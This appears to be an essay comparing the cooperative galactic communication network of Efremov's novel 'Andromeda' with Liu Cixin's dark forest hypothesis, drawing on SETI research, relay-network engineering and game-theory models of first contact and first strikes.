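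Forgan tested the idea of a single club with a simple computer model. He scattered civilizations at random over a ring-shaped zone between 6,000 and 10,000 parsecs from the Galaxy's centre, with more of them towards the inner edge, and gave each an arrival time and a lifetime. He counted two civilizations as connected if light from the older one could reach the younger one's planet before the younger one arose, and if their lifetimes left them a chance to communicate. The earliest civilization led the first group, which included every civilization connected to it. The earliest of those left over led the next group, and so on. Forgan ran the model thirty times for each set of assumptions.

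Forgan usually got several groups, which he calls Galactic Cliques. When civilizations lasted 100,000 years and their arrival dates had a standard deviation of one million years, the number of groups fell to about three once there were more than a thousand civilizations. With a standard deviation of 100 million years, every civilization was on its own until there were more than 300. It is hard to see what could make civilizations all over the Galaxy arise so close together in time. Forgan considers gamma-ray bursts, which might wipe out life on many planets and force it to start again, but they reach no more than a few thousand parsecs.

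Forgan found that 500 civilizations would form a single club only if they lasted more than about 250,000 years on average. He gives the figure as well over a million years in his conclusion and several million in his abstract, so only the rough scale is reliable. He also found that one very old civilization was not enough to unite the rest.

Forgan's model is a harder test for the zoo hypothesis than for the Ring. Forgan asked whether newcomers would develop under rules that others had already agreed on. The Ring needs only a common language and some overlap between neighbours, and its memory machines can pass on a civilization's messages after its death, which the model leaves out. Forgan also assumes that a civilization within reach of earlier signals cannot form its own customs about outsiders without their influence. Efremov's Earth formed such customs in year 72, when signals were arriving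 but nobody could read them.

The novel's Ring may in fact contain several cliques. The unreadable messages from the Galaxy's centre are what one would expect to receive from another clique. Yet some of its members can manage extraordinarily slow exchanges. At the same council meeting, the audience sees a photograph of our Galaxy from outside, sent from the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy. People in the constellation Centaurus had appealed to its inhabitants more than 150,000 years earlier. (At the modern distance, about 160,000 light years, the exchange would have taken over 300,000.)

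### Engineers' versions of the Ring

Civilizations might also form a network because relaying messages takes less energy than sending them directly. A beam spreads as it travels, so reaching twice as far takes four times the energy. McConnell (2015), in *SETI*, imagined sending a message across a Galaxy 100,000 light years wide by way of civilizations 1,000 light years apart. Each hop would cover a hundredth of the distance and use a ten-thousandth of the energy, so all hundred hops together would use a hundredth of the energy of a direct transmission.

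Real beams spread, which gives the Ring a better reason to exist than the novel does. Efremov missed this argument because the beams in his novel do not spread, so it is unclear why the Ring needs relays at all, or why Earth's direct contacts should stop at Deneb.

McConnell's network also resembles the Ring in that a newcomer would need to contact only its nearest neighbours to hear from everyone, and messages from dead civilizations could keep circulating. He suggests that a common language might arise without anyone imposing it, because civilizations would copy the message formats they could understand, and so the easiest formats would spread. This would explain why the Ring's language is easy to learn, though messages in an easy format could still have difficult contents.

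Later proposals mostly put machines between the civilizations. In *Engineering an Interstellar Communications Network by Deploying Relay Probes*, Gertz and Marcy (2022) calculated that the data rate rises with the fourth power of the size of the optics and falls with the square of the distance. They recommend strings of relays less than a light year apart, which would mean more than a dozen relays between Earth and Ross 614.

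Hippke (2020) proposes using stars as lenses in *Interstellar communication network. II. Deep space nodes with gravitational lensing*. A star's gravity bends passing light and focuses it far out in space, where a relay could receive a signal about a billion times stronger. According to the first paper in his series, *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019), matching this would take a great many ordinary relays. Small red stars make weaker lenses, so Ross 614 would be a poor hub. *Stellar Gravitational Lens Engineering for Interstellar Communication and Artifact SETI* (2021) acknowledges that keeping a relay in place for a long time is still an unsolved problem.

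If such relays worked, the Ring would not need its timetable, because links would use so little power that everyone could listen all the time. Hippke (2021), in *Interstellar communication network. III. Locating deep space nodes*, estimates that metre-sized probes could send gigabits per second over parsecs with kilowatts of power. Efremov's Earth needs nearly half its power supply to do the same.

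The science writer Timothy Ferris imagines the most automated version, which Centauri Dreams describes. In it, probes build copies of themselves and run the network without supervision. They store everything they transmit and keep calling worlds that have stopped transmitting, in case anyone is still there. Efremov's Ring also stores its messages in machines, but when Zirda stopped transmitting, a crew of fourteen had to travel there to find out why.

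### Why we hear nothing

In the novel, astronomers missed the Ring's signals because they took them for natural radiation. Bracewell feared something similar. He noted that astronomers had heard very strong radio emissions from Jupiter and ignored them for decades, and he wondered whether unexplained radio echoes from the 1920s had come from a probe. But Jupiter's emissions were natural, and Centauri Dreams reports that a later attempt to read the echoes as a probe's message has been refuted. Astronomers can overlook a strange signal, but these cases give no reason to think they have overlooked an artificial one.

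The engineers' explanation for the silence is that the beams miss us. Centauri Dreams quotes an essay in which Ferris expected nearly all the traffic to travel in pencil-thin beams between known stations. An outsider would see a calm and silent Galaxy that was really "alive with thought". This is physically reasonable, and it follows from the same economy that makes relays attractive. But an empty Galaxy would look the same, as would one full of civilizations hiding in fear.

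Silence is stronger evidence against a nearby civilization that wants to talk than against a distant one. McConnell expects club members to listen for stray radio from new civilizations nearby and then call them. Our broadcasts have travelled about 80 to 100 light years, so by his reckoning a reply could have reached us only from within 40 or 50. They have not yet reached a club whose nearest member is 1,000 light years away. But a civilization at the real 61 Cygni, about eleven light years away, would have had time to hear us and answer, and one as friendly as Efremov's should have done so.

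We could easily miss even a friendly neighbour that transmitted on the Ring's schedule. If it sent us a 45-minute transmission every eight days, an astronomer who pointed a suitable telescope at the right star for an hour at a random time would have less than a one per cent chance of catching any of it. A failed search therefore rules out only signals that were strong enough, on the right frequency and arriving while someone was listening. *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* quotes a similarly limited conclusion by Drake from a book by Michael Michaud. Drake accepted that no large numbers of civilizations were transmitting at many frequencies, "at least not lately".

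Searching for the network's equipment may be more promising than waiting for a stray beam. If a relay in our solar system uses the Sun as a lens, it must be almost exactly opposite the star it communicates with, and Hippke shows how to calculate where it would appear in the sky. Finding nothing there would be evidence against a network of that design, but not against one whose members, like Efremov's, transmit from home.

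## How the Great Ring compares with the dark forest

In Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008), civilizations stay silent because any that reveals itself is likely to be destroyed. The novel is the second in a trilogy about the Trisolarans, who need a new planet and have sent a fleet from Alpha Centauri that will take about four hundred years to reach Earth. A sociologist, Luo Ji, works out why civilizations are dangerous to one another and uses the answer to stop the invasion.

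### Liu's argument

Luo Ji begins with two axioms, which the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) quotes in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*: survival is the primary need of every civilization, and civilizations keep expanding although the total matter in the universe stays the same. In the long run, they therefore all compete for the same matter.

Luo Ji needs two more ideas to explain why one civilization would attack another. The first is the chain of suspicion. Even if I am peaceful and believe that you are, I don't know whether you believe that I am. You might attack out of fear, which gives me a reason to attack first, and you can work that out too. People on Earth can break the chain by talking, but Luo Ji thinks that civilizations with different biology, light years apart, cannot. The second idea is the technological explosion. Humans went from steam engines to atomic bombs in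 about two centuries, almost no time by astronomical standards, so a weak civilization may suddenly overtake a strong one.

A civilization that finds another therefore seems to have no safe choice but to destroy it. Making contact would reveal the finder's position, and leaving the other civilization alone would give it time to grow. Luo Ji compares every civilization to an armed hunter creeping through a dark forest who must "open fire and eliminate" any life he finds. To test the idea, he broadcasts the position of a distant star, and somebody destroys the star. He then threatens to broadcast the position of Trisolaris, and the invaders give in.

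### Where Efremov disagrees

Efremov could accept that civilizations want to survive, but he denies that their intentions are unknowable. By the maturity argument, a starship is evidence that its builders are peaceful, so travellers know something about strangers' intentions before either side has spoken. The novel's humans trust one another even more. When a second ship misses a rendezvous early in the novel, Commander Erg Noor refuses to consider that its crew might have been negligent. "Aeons ago people could be careless or could deceive each other and themselves", he says, but not any more, and he concludes that the ship is lost. Liu's Trisolarans can't deceive one another either, because their thoughts are visible, but this honesty doesn't make them peaceful, and they set out to exterminate humanity.

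Russian writers had questioned the link between technology and character long before Efremov. In the 1890s, Valery Bryusov wrote a novel about a slave-owning colony of Martians. In *Тема внеземных цивилизаций в русской фантастике* (2009), Olga Tenyakova credits him as the first Russian writer to doubt that a society's technical level affected how it was organized.

Efremov also disagrees with Liu about what civilizations want from one another. The Ring's members exchange almost nothing but knowledge, which both sides keep when they share it, whereas a planet taken by one side is lost to the other. For Efremov, the people of CR 519 lost nothing by telling Earth about the green star's planets, where they could not live themselves. By Liu's second axiom, they helped a possible rival expand and gave up matter they could have mined.

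Critics seldom compare Efremov and Liu directly. Kaminski (2021), in *Leaving Gaia behind*, contrasts Liu's "Darwinian battleground" with the peaceful cooperation of *Star Trek*. He also mentions that Chinese science fiction was optimistic in 1957, when Zheng Wenguang published a story about the socialist settlement of Mars. Efremov's novel began to appear the same year. In a postscript that Discover quotes in *China's Dark Forest Answer to Star Wars Optimism*, Liu mocks people who know how humans have treated one another on Earth but expect aliens to obey noble moral rules, a description that would fit the *Tellur*'s crew.

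Efremov and Liu differ in their methods as well as their conclusions. Efremov shows a woman from Epsilon Tucanae dancing, while Liu, according to Big Think, wrote a computer simulation in the early 1990s that reduced each civilization to a single point and included up to 350,000 of them. Liu doesn't necessarily believe that the universe is like the one in his novel, which he called "the worst of all possible universes" in the title of a 2014 essay in Reactor.

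### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a civilization has found another and can contact it, strike it or hide. Let *p* be the chance that the other side is hostile. A peaceful exchange has a payoff of 10. Contact with a hostile side leads to destruction, with a payoff of −100. A strike has a payoff of −1, always works and has no witnesses.

Contact is then worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* on average, or 10 − 110*p*. Striking is worth −1, so contact is better than striking when *p* is below 10 per cent. Hiding is worth 0 if nobody ever finds the hider, so contact is better than hiding when *p* is below about 9.1 per cent.

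Liu would object that extinction is far worse than a loss of 100. The table shows the results if it counts as a loss of 10,000. The last column also includes a harm the example has so far left out, treating the killing of a peaceful civilization as equally bad as one's own destruction.

| Cost of destruction | Contact beats striking if *p* is below | Contact beats undiscovered hiding if *p* is below | Contact beats striking, counting innocent victims, if *p* is below |
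|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.1% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 0.11% | 0.10% | 50% |

Efremov puts *p* near zero, so he would choose contact in every case. Liu needs only to claim that nobody can be sure *p* is below one in a thousand, which is much easier to defend than the claim that most strangers are hostile.

But the last column shows that his conclusion also depends on giving the victims' lives no weight. If their lives count, raising the stakes makes hardly any difference, because the stakes rise for both sides. Smith similarly objects that it may be wise to fear a murderous civilization but not rational to become one. Liu's first axiom rules out weighing the victims' lives against a civilization's own survival, which it puts before everything else.

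Even if a civilization gives no weight to its victims, hiding is often better than striking. If a hostile civilization would find the hider with probability *d*, the expected loss from hiding is 100*pd*, and striking is better only if this exceeds 1. If *p* is 10 per cent, *d* would have to be above 10 per cent. But if destruction is counted as a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, striking is better once *d* exceeds 0.1 per cent.

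### Is striking first safe?

Real strikes might fail, and Changkun Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* (2026) models this with a strike that destroys its target with probability *q*. If the strike fails, the target learns who attacked and strikes back with the same chance of success. When extinction is by far the largest loss, Ou finds that striking first is better only if the chance of being attacked is above about 1 − *q*. That threshold is about 10 per cent for a strike that works nine times in ten and 70 per cent for one that works three times in ten.

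In the worked example *q* is 1, so the threshold could fall towards zero as extinction became worse. With an unreliable weapon, the threshold cannot fall below 1 − *q*, however bad extinction is, because a failed attack also risks extinction.

Ou also shows that Liu's two axioms are not enough to produce a dark forest. Civilizations that satisfied both could live in peace if they could verify each other's intentions, or if somebody enforced their treaties. Adding the chain of suspicion does not make the axioms sufficient. Suppose that 1 per cent of civilizations would attack regardless. In a simple version of the argument, each round adds the danger that peaceful civilizations will attack out of fear, and the estimated risk passes one half after about seventy rounds. But this assumes that at every level of fear, however low, some peaceful civilizations would strike. If they are all alike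 and none would strike over a 1 per cent risk, each can work out that the others won't, and the risk stays at 1 per cent.

The technological explosion is a further difficulty for Liu because it makes strikes less reliable. The starships of Efremov's Earth reach five-sixths of the speed of light. If its people saw something alarming at Deneb, 398 light years away, and launched a weapon at that speed, it would arrive about 876 years after the event they saw, which is longer than Earth has belonged to the Ring. By then, a civilization capable of suddenly overtaking its rivals might well have learned to stop the weapon.

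A rival's technological explosion is more dangerous to fast travellers than to people who stay at home. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) considers ships travelling so close to the speed of light that a year elsewhere lasts less than an hour on board. A rival could develop for a century while the crew aged about four days, and the paper describes this as a strong motive for hiding or for destroying rivals in advance. Most of the Ring's members never leave their own planets, so they don't fall behind in this way.

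Other civilizations may also notice an attack. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, examined sixteen analyses of when to strike first, and ten of them assume that the attacker knows everyone who could intervene. Among the exceptions, Janne Korhonen argued in 2013 that an attacker must identify, hit and destroy its target, and then escape retaliation by civilizations it may not have detected. If it has an independent 95 per cent chance of succeeding at each of these four steps, it still has a 19 per cent chance of being punished. Chao Yu concluded in 2015 that the safest response to discovering another civilization is to avoid contact, since a more powerful one might detect the attack.

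Dam's own model includes a civilization that knows a neighbour will attack and whose own strike would work nine times in ten. It expects to be alive at the start of 2.63 of the next three periods if it strikes, and 1.91 if it does nothing. But an unseen civilization might intervene by helping it, attacking it or dealing with the aggressor. Dam proves that striking is guaranteed to remain better, whatever else the civilization believes, only if it puts the chance of intervention at 44.5 per cent or less. With two hundred further periods, the limit falls to 3.9 per cent. Above the limit, striking may still be better, but the civilization cannot tell from what it knows about the aggressor alone.

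Cooperation faces the same kind of limit, even with a partner known to return it, so Dam's result supports Efremov no more than it supports Liu. Unseen neighbours can also change the effect of a strike. In one of Dam's examples, attacking a harmless target more than doubles the attacker's expected survival, because the strike draws a weak predator whose attack leads a strong one to hunt elsewhere.

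Some models come closer to Liu's dark forest. According to Dam, Kuusela and Roy (2024) found that selfish civilizations always produce a warlike universe, although in their model everyone knows where everyone else is and attacks arrive instantly. In Kwan Hong Tan's 2026 simulation, where civilizations enter and leave a galaxy, a dark forest forms only under some conditions. This seems more plausible than a law of universal war or universal friendship.

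### Can a civilization hide?

Smith's main objection is that the forest is not very dark, because space is mostly transparent and an advanced civilization could build large telescopes or send probes. He calculates that seeing details one centimetre across on a planet ten light years away would take an array of telescopes as wide as Saturn's orbit, which nobody is likely to build, but large structures and sources of waste energy would be much easier to see. Earth's atmosphere has contained a lot of oxygen for about two billion years, which distant astronomers could read as a sign of life, so powerful civilizations that destroyed every living planet they could find would have had plenty of time to destroy ours.

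Liu could reply that they attack only civilizations, and that ours became visible very recently. Smith then asks who does the killing if everyone is hiding. Navarro and Pereau (2026), in *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy*, offer a partial answer. As Dam describes one of their games, many civilizations discover the same exposed planet, and each would like somebody else to destroy it. As their number grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is the cost of attacking and *v* the benefit of the planet's destruction. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 100, the limit is 99 per cent. But the attack is anonymous, so the game leaves out the witnesses who worried Korhonen and Yu.

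Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that if we found a civilization nearby, there would probably be many others we had not found, and something must have kept them from attacking us. Each side could then expect restraint from the other. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why civilizations hold back. If they do so because they fear exposure, calling out to strangers could remove that restraint.

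The dark forest can explain the Fermi paradox only if it keeps nearly every civilization silent. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that even if 99 per cent of civilizations destroyed themselves, the survivors' silence would still need explaining, and much the same is true if 99 per cent hid. The paper's calculation, which allows for how little we know about the origin of life and intelligence, finds that we could easily be alone in the Galaxy. If we are, the silence supports neither the Great Ring nor the dark forest.

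### One hostile member

The Ring's size could be a serious weakness. If each of a thousand members independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of being hostile, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one was. Members exchange call signs, pictures of their planets and reports of newly discovered worlds, so a hostile member could learn where many of the others lived just by listening.

Centuries of contact may not give Efremov's people enough evidence that their neighbours are peaceful. A common rough rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, puts the chance that the next encounter is hostile at about 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* peaceful encounters and no hostile ones. Earth would need more than nine hundred peaceful encounters to get below the 0.11 per cent threshold in the worked example, and a patient enemy would seem peaceful until it attacked. Even a sincere promise of friendship from a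 distant member could be out of date when it arrived, because the member's government might have changed since sending it.

Civilizations that share knowledge don't lose it, but they may not both be safer. Earth owes its starship fuel to the Ring, for example, and a fast starship is also a weapon. At five-sixths of the speed of light, every kilogram of a ship carries the energy of about 17 million tons of TNT, so three kilograms would match the largest nuclear bomb ever exploded. Planets move predictably and can't dodge, so distance protects the Ring's members less than it first appears to. By spreading knowledge that leads to starships, the Ring also helps to cause the technological explosions that Liu's civilizations fear.

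The Ring's best defence may be its members' patience. Ou shows that cooperation can survive long delays if each side expects to be punished for breaking it and cares enough about the distant future. Members of the Ring care a great deal about the distant future, since they spend enormous amounts of energy on messages whose answers they will never hear. Punishment would be harder to arrange, because a destroyed planet can't retaliate and the novel mentions no plan for others to retaliate on its behalf.

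Liu's trilogy contains a peace of this kind. Luo Ji's threat forces the Trisolarans to share their advanced technology, so the two peoples exchange knowledge without trusting each other. The peace lasts for decades, until the Trisolarans judge that Luo Ji's successor would not carry out the threat and attack as soon as she takes over.

### Should anyone call first?

Astronomers face a version of this choice. In 1974 they used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a short message towards M13, a globular cluster about 25,000 light years away. Supporters of Active SETI, the practice of deliberately messaging other civilizations, want to send more messages, while opponents say this could endanger everyone on Earth. *The Cosmos Flickers for You* (Wang, 2024) quotes the writer Bogna Konior's summary of the dark forest, in which "Why are you shouting?" replaces the question of why the universe is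 silent.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, question the assumption that we could translate an alien message. They also apply a model of the Cold War to first contact, in which war is the safer choice for each side if neither can communicate, although both would prefer peace. According to Dam, they add that concluding we should strike first "might be premature". Steven Firth disputes this pessimism in a paper described in *First contact could turn out well for humanity* (2023). He believes that communication is possible, that contact is unlikely to threaten our existence and that both sides could gain a great deal. Koberlein, in *Place Your Bets*, adds that European colonizers came to the Americas to conquer, whereas first contact with aliens would more likely be an exchange of information by radio, which is much closer to the Ring than to an invasion.

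The dark forest also appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, uses it to argue that any advanced civilization we encounter would probably be an artificial general intelligence and a threat to our existence. *Game Theory Effect of Potential Alien Civilizations on AI* treats the possibility of hostile aliens as a reason for humans and AI systems to depend on one another.

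The case for keeping quiet is stronger than the case for striking first. In Ou's model, hiding is better if some civilizations are hostile, calling out makes discovery more likely and extinction is bad enough. This result doesn't depend on whether strikes usually succeed or whether fear spreads. Civilizations might also keep quiet for reasons other than fear. Tenyakova quotes the Soviet science writer V. Komarov, who reported an estimate that a "cosmic club" would work best with about a thousand members if they were 100 light years apart. Komarov concluded that such a club would be unlikely to advertise itself.

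Efremov's Earth took less of a risk than today's supporters of Active SETI propose, because Kam Amat only listened, and people on Earth replied only after they knew that somebody friendly was out there. The people of 61 Cygni had to greet a planet that had never answered them, and the woman from Epsilon Tucanae appealed to worlds she could not be sure existed. Neither would have called if they had followed Ou's reasoning.
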